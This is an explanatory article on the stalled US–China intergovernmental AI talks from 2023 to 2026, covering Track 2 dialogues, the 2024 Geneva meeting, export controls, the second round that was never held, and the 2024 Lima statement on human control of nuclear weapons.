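# The stalled US–China government talks on AI, 2024–2026

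## How the two governments came to talk about AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and their officials first met to discuss its dangers in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That August the two governments agreed to a second round, but it had not taken place by May 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

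Four months later, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for all AI, not only AI that exceeds human abilities. Chinese officials call the same body the China–US AI Dialogue. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the presidents also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. People disagree about why the two governments took so long to get from a first meeting to a standing dialogue, and the answer affects how much to expect from a future agreement between them.

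### Track 1 and Track 2

Diplomats sort international talks into "tracks". Track 1 is official diplomacy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) defines as direct communication between governments through diplomats, heads of state and other authorities. Track 2 brings together private experts, often academics, retired officers and former officials. In Track 1.5, serving officials join the experts in a personal capacity. Track 2 is useful largely because nothing agreed there binds a government. Participants usually know their government's position but need not defend it, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). The same group can also keep meeting for years. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track 2 talks that later became official.

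Unofficial talks on AI began several years before the official ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, meeting quietly in neutral countries. By April 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, both sides accepted that AI-enabled weapons should operate under human oversight and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also begun a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they compared the two governments' published definitions of six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", without trying to settle on common ones.

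The glossary that came out of five years of meetings addressed basic misunderstandings. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the Track 2 talks around 2020. He told DefenseScoop, for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that the Americans and the Chinese meant different things by lethal autonomous weapons and found this out only when each side wrote down its definition. Another American participant, a former senior official, described a role-play between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which a weapon's algorithm goes wrong and kills the other country's pilot. The players soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident. A military could not prove that it was unless it had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency.

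A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop anonymously that without Track 2, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven deliverables of the 2023 summit. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to grow comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders, and that former officials could help by briefing their old colleagues informally. AI companies had also joined unofficial talks by then. Il Sole 24 Ore, relaying a Financial Times report, described two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023 at which people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere discussed AI risk with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions, with the governments' knowledge.

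The participant's claim calls for some caution, since people who give up their time to unofficial talks have reason to think well of them. Other events were also drawing attention to AI. In the month before the summit, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs, and two weeks before it both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from a summit in Britain. It seems safer to credit Track 2 with making the topic familiar than with putting it on the agenda. Camp and Bachman's *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) cites a count of eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between 2022 and the spring of 2024. Only two dealt specifically with the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose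 systems, and most participants came from foreign policy or the military. The experts had therefore done more to prepare for talks on weapons than for the talks on advanced models that American officials wanted.

### The Woodside summit

President Joe Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, during the nearby Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Relations were poor, and China had suspended defence contacts in August 2022. The White House mainly wanted to restore military-to-military communication and get Chinese help against the trade in fentanyl ingredients. AI came third in the list Biden read to reporters that evening. According to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023), he promised that experts from both countries would discuss "risk and safety issues" associated with AI.

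The two leaders signed no joint text on AI. Each government published its own readout, a summary of the meeting that the other side does not approve, and the two differ on what the talks were for. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirm a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), they agree to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI". The Chinese readout does not mention AI risks or safety. Elsewhere it lists AI with climate change as an emerging field of common interest in which the two countries should cooperate. Xinhua's two-sentence notice, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't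 talks on AI* (2023), adds only the meeting's location.

Both governments announced that talks would happen, but neither readout gave a date, an agenda or the rank of the people who would attend. Matt Sheehan, who wrote the AI portion of Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023) for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that the Chinese wording was vague. Sheehan added that it was unclear who would speak for China. The Cyberspace Administration of China had written the country's AI rules and taken the lead on its Global AI Governance Initiative, while the Ministry of Science and Technology had headed the delegation to the British summit. Sheehan advised beginning with mutual awareness and the exchange of good practice, and leaving binding agreements for later, because domestic regulation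 in each country was likely to matter more.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later gave an account consistent with the difference between the two texts. In a Los Angeles Times article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he recalled that Xi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere in authorising the talks but felt far less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Sullivan was interpreting the other side's views and has a stake in the talks' reputation, but a government that saw the problem as distant would have had little reason to mention it in its readout.

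### The export controls

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips used to train AI models, along with the equipment needed to make advanced chips. Exporters had to apply for a licence and could generally expect to be refused. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded by designing slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers that fell just outside the limits. On 17 October 2023, four weeks before the Woodside summit, the department redrew the limits to cover those chips and extended the licensing rules to other countries through which chips might reach China. US officials said the controls were meant to protect national security by keeping American hardware from helping the Chinese military build AI systems, weapons and supercomputers. They called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls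 on a narrow set of technologies.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) explains that Chinese officials regard US technology controls as broad and see them as part of the same subject as AI safety. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Biden at Woodside that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain" the country's development, and asked him to lift unilateral sanctions. The United States was withholding the chips needed for advanced AI while proposing talks about its dangers, and any limit that came out of those talks could hold China back a second time. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". American officials kept the two subjects apart. One of them told the South China Morning Post (2024), at the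 time of the Geneva meeting, that policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation".

### Two explanations for the stall

The structural explanation is that the talks stalled because of a lasting rivalry over power, chips and trust, and would have stalled whoever was in office. On this view, the United States will not trade away its lead in chips, China will not accept limits while it is behind, and neither government believes the other's assurances. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest because there is no mutual trust. If the structural explanation is right, the same quarrel should surface under both Biden and Trump, and should persist even when the two sides are on good terms. Supporters can point to the latest meeting between Trump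 and Xi, in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders were warm towards each other but that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Supporters also have to explain why the channel reopened in 2026 while the rivalry continued.

The contingent explanation attributes the stall to elections, personnel, summit calendars and other things that could have gone differently. The Geneva meeting took place less than six months before a US presidential election. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to "pick up that dialogue" but found little interest. Preparation may have mattered as well. Ryan Hass, a former US official who interviewed Edelman for the Brookings podcast, called the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic" because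 the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. If the contingent explanation is right, better groundwork or a different election result could have kept the channel going, and whether talks continue should depend more on changes in people and events than on changes in the balance of power. But a badly prepared meeting may itself be a symptom of distrust, and Sullivan's testimony cannot settle the matter because it supports both explanations.

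The choice between them matters most for what may be called a treaty-first plan. Such a plan prepares for the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and its early and necessary step is a binding international agreement that includes the United States and China. It requires both governments to negotiate in time, and it requires verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

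| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside | Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI. |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials of the two governments meet on AI for the first time. |
| 27–29 August 2024 | Beijing | During a visit by Sullivan, the two sides agree to a second round, which does not take place. |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. |
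| 30 October 2025 | Busan | Trump and Xi meet, mainly about trade; the AI talks do not resume. |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. |
| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agree on the SI Dialogue and on a channel for AI incidents. |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety risks; the chip dispute continues. |

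## Geneva, May 2024: the first meeting

The first meeting took place six months after the Woodside promise. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first formal talks (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, Reuters, 13 May 2024). On 14 May roughly nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. According to Bloomberg's *Seven hours in Geneva hotel highlights US-China struggle on AI*, which The Japan Times (2024) also carried, officials on both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

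The session was private, so the evidence for what happened comes from each government's announcements beforehand, the readouts that followed, and the recollections of participants and people close to them. Most of those recollections are American and date from 2026, when the two governments were about to try again and the people giving these accounts had views on how to approach the new talks.

### The agenda

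American officials described a narrow meeting when they briefed reporters the Friday before. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quoted a senior official who wanted "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI", with an emphasis on advanced systems, and expected no deliverables. The official also ruled out joint research and any other technical collaboration. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, added that the two sides would compare what each meant by "risk" and "safety", explain their domestic approaches and exchange views on international governance. American officials did not expect a joint statement, so its absence is weak evidence that the meeting went badly.

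The Chinese foreign ministry and the White House both described the agenda on 13 May, and the Chinese version was broader. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the two sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) listed only how each government understood the risks of advanced AI and sought to address them. The last item on the Chinese list was open-ended, which left room for China to raise chip controls. American participants later recalled their disappointment when the talks turned to export controls, but this was predictable from the two announcements.

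Before the meeting, a US official told reporters that China's rapid deployment of AI in civilian, military and security settings often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and that the talks would let Washington raise this directly. NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024) quoted the reasoning behind the meeting: "Intense competition requires intense diplomacy to reduce the risk of miscalculation".

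Nuclear weapons were less certain to be discussed. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match an American declaration that only humans, never AI, would decide to use them. When reporters asked whether the United States would prioritize this in Geneva, an official said Washington expected to cover "the full range of risks" and would not prejudge specifics, according to Martina and Hunnicutt.

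### The delegations

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The delegation also included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, chaired for China. The White House readout lists six bodies in the Chinese delegation: the foreign ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planner), the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

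Both American chairs dealt with technology as a matter of national security, which suited both discussing AI's dangers and refusing to discuss chips. The Commerce Department enforced the chip controls and also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, which was preparing to test advanced models. The institute's work is the more likely reason for the department's presence, since American officials had ruled out any bargaining over the controls.

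After Woodside, Matt Sheehan had asked who would speak for China. In Geneva, a regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side, although the obvious candidates, the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry, also attended. Geopolitechs, a newsletter by a former international lawyer, noted that the foreign ministry's arms control department handles negotiations on global AI governance but did not lead here. It concluded that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as part of China–US relations, much like climate talks, and put AI safety second, while Washington saw a professional exchange about risk. The inference is reasonable, although a regional department would be a natural host for any new channel between two governments. The presence of the planning commission and the industry ministry also supports it, since both work mainly on economic development.

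Neither list includes a defence ministry or an AI company, so the delegates discussed the most advanced models without their developers, and any discussion of military AI took place without the people who would use it.

### The two readouts

The governments published separate accounts of the meeting on 15 May. China's text first appeared on the WeChat account of Yang's department, and Geopolitechs translated it. The table compares the two texts by subject.

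| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the meeting | To discuss AI risk and safety | To exchange views on AI's technological risks, global governance and other issues of concern to each side |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Development | AI should serve sustainable development in rich and poor countries, which requires safe, secure and trustworthy systems | Both sides described what they were doing to promote economic and social development through AI |
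| International governance | Countries should go on building a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Countries should agree on a framework and standards, with the United Nations (UN) as the main channel |
| Complaint | The United States raised concerns over "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | China objected to US "restrictions and pressure" on China in the field of AI |
| What comes next | The two sides need open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | Both sides remain committed to what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

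The complaints drew most of the press coverage. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that the NSC spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, had not explained what kind of misuse the Americans meant or who else was responsible for it. The article mentioned China's surveillance system, which uses street cameras and tracks people through chat apps. Geopolitechs also guessed that the Americans meant surveillance, along with disinformation and human rights, and suspected that the phrase was partly for American voters. The officials' briefing before the meeting suggests a different emphasis, since they spoke mostly of military and security uses.

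English versions of the Chinese complaint vary in strength. "Pressure" is the mildest translation of a word that is closer to "suppression". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its English website, uses "restrictions and repression". Every version gives China's position and no American reply. The US readout omits export controls, and the Chinese one omits misuse. Each government therefore told its public that it had confronted the other, and neither reported having to respond to criticism.

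The two texts are closer on development than the complaints suggest. The American wording about safe, secure and trustworthy AI follows the title of a resolution that the United States sponsored in the UN General Assembly that March and that the Assembly adopted without a vote. The two sides disagreed over how much authority the UN should have. China wanted it to be the main place for negotiating a framework and standards, which Keaten and Chan observed could sideline the United States. Geopolitechs noticed that the Americans avoided the words "rules" and "standards" and took no position on the UN's role. In its readout, China also expressed willingness to work with the United States on the framework, which suggests that it was not calling for a UN-led process just to avoid a bilateral one.

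### What participants and scholars said later

The most detailed criticism came two years later in the Los Angeles Times, from four anonymous people who had attended. They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. By their account, the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about AI escaping human control as academic and almost theoretical, and soon turned the conversation to export controls. The four describe the meeting in terms of what the Americans had hoped for. Bloomberg's report, published the month of the meeting, was warmer and described alarm about nuclear war on both sides. The two accounts could both be true if the delegates agreed about nuclear weapons and disagreed about advanced models.

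Sullivan, who did not claim to have been in the room, gave the newspaper his own explanation. He said Chinese officials were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, would soon transform the world. They were more interested in spreading AI through the economy, so American concern about misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and loss of control seemed "a bit abstract" to them. However, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted Chinese claims of indifference to AGI and ignorance of its risks. He argued that China trailed the United States because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen to lag.

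If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials could change their minds as the systems improved, and a later meeting might go better. If Remler is right, the indifference was at least partly a bargaining position, and Beijing would have reason to keep it up for as long as China was behind. Geopolitechs offers some support for Sullivan, because it shows that at least some informed people in the Chinese debate found the American case unproven. Its author, who was writing soon after the meeting and had no negotiating position to protect, thought that governments might still need "concrete research to prove the existence" of existential risks, a term the newsletter applied to AI's use in controlling or making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

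The newsletter also explains why American talk of safety may have carried little weight. Its author had attended several expert discussions that year and reported that most Chinese specialists cared more about China's right to develop AI and how far the US controls would go. Some thought China was already ahead in regulation. Chinese companies had to watermark AI-generated content, use lawful training data and pass safety evaluations. The United States had no AI law from Congress, only an executive order that might not survive the election and voluntary promises from companies. Chinese officials and businesses therefore had little confidence that Washington would regulate its own industry.

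Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at Biden's NSC, links the Chinese suspicion of a trap that Sullivan described to Chinese thinking about arms control. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading strategists in the Chinese military describe arms control as a "struggle" by which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet decline. Chinese diplomats may not share these views, but McGuire's own 2026 recommendation would do little to reassure them. McGuire wants talks confined to safety, along with export controls tight enough to widen the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, so that China accepts constraints from a position of weakness.

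Several American analysts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in the Carnegie commentary *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States sent technical experts who wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. McGuire says more bluntly that the Chinese government sent "diplomats who complained". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for Brookings, call the meeting a "mismatch" that let the discussion drift into politics and trade. They recommend that both governments send senior officials and technical specialists.

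The published delegation lists complicate this story. Chhabra and Center were policy officials, and the Chinese delegation included the agency that writes China's AI rules and the ministries for science and industry. Neither government published the names of most delegates, so outsiders cannot check how many on either side had technical training. Perhaps the Chinese specialists were junior, or were told to let Yang's department do the talking. MacCarthy and Schonander also state that the meeting focused on military applications of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the American agenda or with the absence of both defence ministries. It is safest to say only that the people who spoke for China treated the meeting as diplomacy, while the Americans had prepared for something closer to a technical seminar.

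The exchange would have been lopsided even if the delegations had been better matched. China-US Focus reported a month after the talks that the Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology and proposed joint AI research and development projects. American officials had publicly ruled out both before the meeting, so the Chinese side could expect neither in return for discussing AI's dangers. McGuire takes the Chinese conduct as proof that Beijing regards safety dialogues as a means of catching up. The evidence fits that reading, but it also fits ordinary bargaining. Singer writes that a "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would relax the controls in exchange for stronger Chinese safety commitments, failed in 2024, but doesn't specify whether anyone formally proposed it in Geneva.

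Most of the Chinese accounts come from scholars and state media. In *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), published by the state-run Global Times, Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University described China's complaint about US restrictions as part of a responsible approach to AI, because it drew attention to conduct that obstructed cooperation. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought American officials' remarks before the meeting showed that hardliners in Washington would not change, though China still hoped to cooperate. Both men treat export controls as a proper subject for the talks, whereas the American accounts treat them as a diversion.

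Later Chinese accounts are calmer. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) describes in-depth discussions of risks and governance in Geneva and does not mention a quarrel. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua centre that runs the Track 2 dialogue with Brookings, writes that Beijing has consistently asked for substantive technical engagement and opposed politicised discussions (*中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, 2026, also published in English in Foreign Policy). The American participants remember almost the reverse. The two sides may have understood "technical engagement" differently, since Chinese officials in 2024 seem to have included joint research in it and the Americans did not.

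Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Governments have the power to make policy and manage crises, but much of the knowledge about frontier risks is in companies, universities and safety research groups. On this view, sending more officials with technical backgrounds would have helped the Geneva talks only a little, because the people who knew most about the systems worked outside government.

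### What the meeting settled

At Geneva, each government learned who would represent the other and which grievances to expect, and the two showed that they could discuss AI for a day despite poor relations. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, called this an important precedent but noted that the officials were mid-level and that both sides had set a low bar. The American agenda had included comparing definitions, but neither readout reports a common definition of risk or safety, a working group or a date for another meeting. According to the Chinese readout, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, which they had already accepted when they signed the Bletchley Declaration.

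The Geneva meeting probably advanced the idea behind the two presidents' statement that November on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but probably wasn't its source. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's AI Safety in China, says the dialogue "produced" the statement. Bloomberg's report makes a connection plausible, since delegates on both sides apparently said they feared a nuclear war started by a machine. But neither readout mentions nuclear weapons, and the State Department had been asking China for such a statement before the meeting.

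The outcome did not by itself make a second round unlikely. Both governments described the day as constructive. Geopolitechs, which called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", expected another session. In early June the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, Nathaniel Fick, expressed interest in continuing and, according to China-US Focus, suggested that the governments could exchange information on how they were aligning frontier systems with human values. In August the two governments agreed to meet again, which suggests that their officials did not consider the first meeting a waste of time.

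The meeting left little prospect of a productive second round. The United States would not discuss export controls, China insisted on including them, and nothing that happened in Geneva gave either side a reason to give way. Ryan Hass has blamed poor preparation for the clash of expectations. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the governments had six months to prepare and still announced different agendas on the eve of the meeting. The clash over the agenda therefore supports the structural explanation. The selection of delegates fits the contingent explanation better, since either government could have sent different people, though Beijing's choice of a regional department to lead also reflected what it wanted from the talks.

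The meeting also left the channel easy to abandon. The talks had no permanent staff, no fixed calendar, and no joint project that would suffer if one side lost interest. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observed in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* that the real test would be whether the talks continued. A week after Geneva, with eight months left in Biden's term, RSIS warned that a Trump administration might suspend them.

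## August 2024 to January 2025: a second round agreed and not held

Sullivan travelled to Beijing three months after the Geneva meeting and met Wang Yi on 27 and 28 August 2024. The Phnom Penh Post's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* reported that, before the trip, an American official told reporters Washington wanted to clear up misperceptions and was not seeking specific deliverables. The Chinese government nevertheless made a specific announcement about AI when the talks ended.

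### Two accounts of the August agreement

The Chinese text comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). According to its last sentence, the two sides agreed on "institutional arrangements" such as a video call between theatre commanders (the officers who run each country's forces in a region) and another round of official AI talks, to be held "at an appropriate time".

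The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) does not mention a second round. It describes Sullivan and Wang discussing "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including "AI safety and risk", and includes a plan to hold the commanders' call "in the near future". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, which covers a meeting the next day, again lists AI safety and risk among the Woodside commitments but does not mention another meeting.

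The public evidence for an agreed second round therefore comes from the Chinese side. Washington did not contradict it, and Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* treated the agreement as settled. Perhaps the Americans preferred not to announce a meeting that had no date. Still, China was the more forthcoming government about the second round, which counts somewhat against later American accounts that Beijing had little interest in the talks.

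The phrase "at an appropriate time" set no deadline and let each side judge when conditions were right. The rest of the Chinese readout suggests what conditions Beijing had in mind. Wang urged the United States to stop arming Taiwan and to end its "suppression" of China in trade and technology. He did not make either demand a condition for AI talks, but Beijing could have used them as a reason to wait.

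### An autumn without a meeting

The commanders held their call on 10 September, less than two weeks after Sullivan's visit, but the second round of AI talks did not take place. Neither government has publicly explained why, and the former officials who have spoken about the channel do not describe a proposed date, an invitation or a refusal. The record does not seem to show who delayed the talks.

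The closest thing to testimony from the time comes from Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador in Beijing, who told a New York forum by video link on 26 September that conversations on AI were at "a very early stage", according to the Atlantic Council, which hosted the event. Burns wanted an in-depth discussion, particularly about military AI, and hoped that "the Chinese will be ready to meet us". His remarks imply that Washington was willing to discuss military risks and Beijing was not yet. Beijing may still have been ready for another meeting like the first one in Geneva, where neither defence ministry had been listed.

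According to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024), an unofficial group met by video on 7 August for its own second session, with former Chinese ambassador to Washington Cui Tiankai on one side and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers on the other. Officials could also have met by video in an afternoon if both governments had wanted to.

By mid-November the second round was no longer in public view. The White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records a briefing by senior American officials on 13 November, three days before Biden and Xi were due to meet in Lima. One official described "difficult but productive conversations" on AI and credited them with the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions. The first of those resolutions passed in March, two months before the Geneva talks,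 so the official must have been counting contacts outside the formal channel. Asked what Biden hoped to bring home, the official wanted to keep the three channels from Woodside working, and singled out "law enforcement and mil-mil" but not AI, the third.

The readouts from Lima do not mention a second round either, and nobody announced that the plan for one had lapsed. The Chinese readout states that the two sides "have had" a candid and constructive dialogue on AI, and the American one refers to building on such a dialogue.

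### Possible reasons

All explanations for why the second round was not held are inferences by former officials or outside analysts. Sullivan's remark that Xi and Wang expected a long process would explain a lack of hurry in Beijing, but he was describing their general attitude, not a decision about the second round. Hass, who was no longer in government, has said that the Biden team tried an AI dialogue "once", which would fit a second round that was never scheduled. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel draws on a career as a US diplomat to argue that political crises have ended many US–China dialogues, and cites the talks China suspended after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Kimmel does not apply this to autumn 2024. At least four pressures affected the channel in those months, and their dates help show how much each could explain.

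The presidential election of 5 November came before a second round was held. Chinese officials had reason to hold back, since any understanding with Biden's team might have lasted only weeks. But the campaign did not stop other talks. According to the November briefing, the two militaries' working group on crisis communications met in late October, and the militaries held maritime safety talks in early November. The climate envoys were meeting that same week. If the election did stop the AI talks, it was probably because they were less useful than the others. Naval officers who operate near each other need to talk whoever is president, and neither government had yet found a similar everyday use for the AI talks.

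Chip controls were the second pressure on the talks, though the new rules came too late to explain why no second round was held in the autumn. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, and of two dozen more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 firms and institutions, most of them Chinese, to a list of entities that need a licence to receive American technology. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day.

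On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the department issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required exporters to get permission to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, though eighteen close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries faced caps, and China remained shut out. The framework also placed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These controls applied only to the most capable models, and only if their developers had not released the weights publicly.

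These two rules probably ended any chance of a meeting in Biden's last weeks. They could have caused the delay in September and October only if Chinese officials expected them. The officials had good reason to, since Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the administration would support its chip policy until the end of the term and urge the next team to keep it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which opposes the policy, names Sullivan among the officials most attached to controlling "choke point technologies". Beijing was dealing with him on both AI safety and the controls. But in August, after two years of chip controls, the Chinese government had still agreed to a second round, so its objection to the controls did not rule out a meeting.

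Taiwan's effect on the AI talks is harder to judge. China suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island but agreed to more AI talks only six weeks later, so it seems to have treated the two channels differently. Tension rose again in October, when China held large exercises around Taiwan and Washington approved about $2 billion in new arms sales. The military working groups met anyway. Relations in the autumn of 2024 were good enough for several kinds of talks, though RSIS (2024) was surely right to warn after Geneva that nobody could wholly separate AI talks from overall relations.

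Staff departures mattered most at the end of Biden's term. Chhabra, who had led the American side in Geneva with Center, worked under Sullivan at the National Security Council, and both men's jobs ended with that term. Burns left his post on 17 January 2025 after two and a half years, Michigan Public reported in *U.S. Ambassador exits China, saying the global rival 'underestimated the U.S.'* (2025). The channel thus lost its American officials, while the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department remained in place. These departures do not explain why nothing happened while Chhabra and Sullivan were still in office.

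Most likely, neither government cancelled the second round, but neither expected enough from it to set a date, and in a crowded autumn the meetings that already had dates went ahead instead. This explanation is also a guess, but it does not assume that either side secretly refused.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Sullivan told reporters that this was the first time the two countries had made the nuclear statement.

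China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs first posted *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), which contains the nuclear sentence but leaves out military AI and the risks of AI systems. Less than four hours later it posted a spokesperson's fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both points in words close to the American ones. The similar wording suggests that officials had settled the language beforehand. The fuller version also went further than the Chinese readout of the Woodside meeting, which had not mentioned AI risk.

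Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence agreed at Lima took "more than a year of negotiation". That puts the start of the negotiation before Woodside, when the two governments did not yet have an AI channel. He was more guarded in 2024. When a reporter asked whether China's position had moved, he replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left the press to "fill in the gaps" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

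The text was most probably agreed through the channel between Sullivan and Wang. An official at the November briefing called it a place for "difficult, low-profile conversations" and said the Americans had been working towards the Lima meeting since Sullivan's August visit. Kimmel mentions in passing that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, and this may have been a second channel. Neither government mentioned such a group in its account of Lima, so Kimmel's remark is hard to weigh, but a small group of nuclear specialists would help explain how the text was finished without another AI meeting.

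China had reasons to resist. Sullivan wrote that Chinese officials are sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals in general, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would expose a difference with Moscow. In Lima, a reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to sign a text on the same subject at a conference in Seoul. Beijing had also been avoiding nuclear talks more generally. American officials complained in 2024 that it had given no "substantive response" to three risk-reduction proposals and would not schedule a follow-up to a November 2023 arms-control meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

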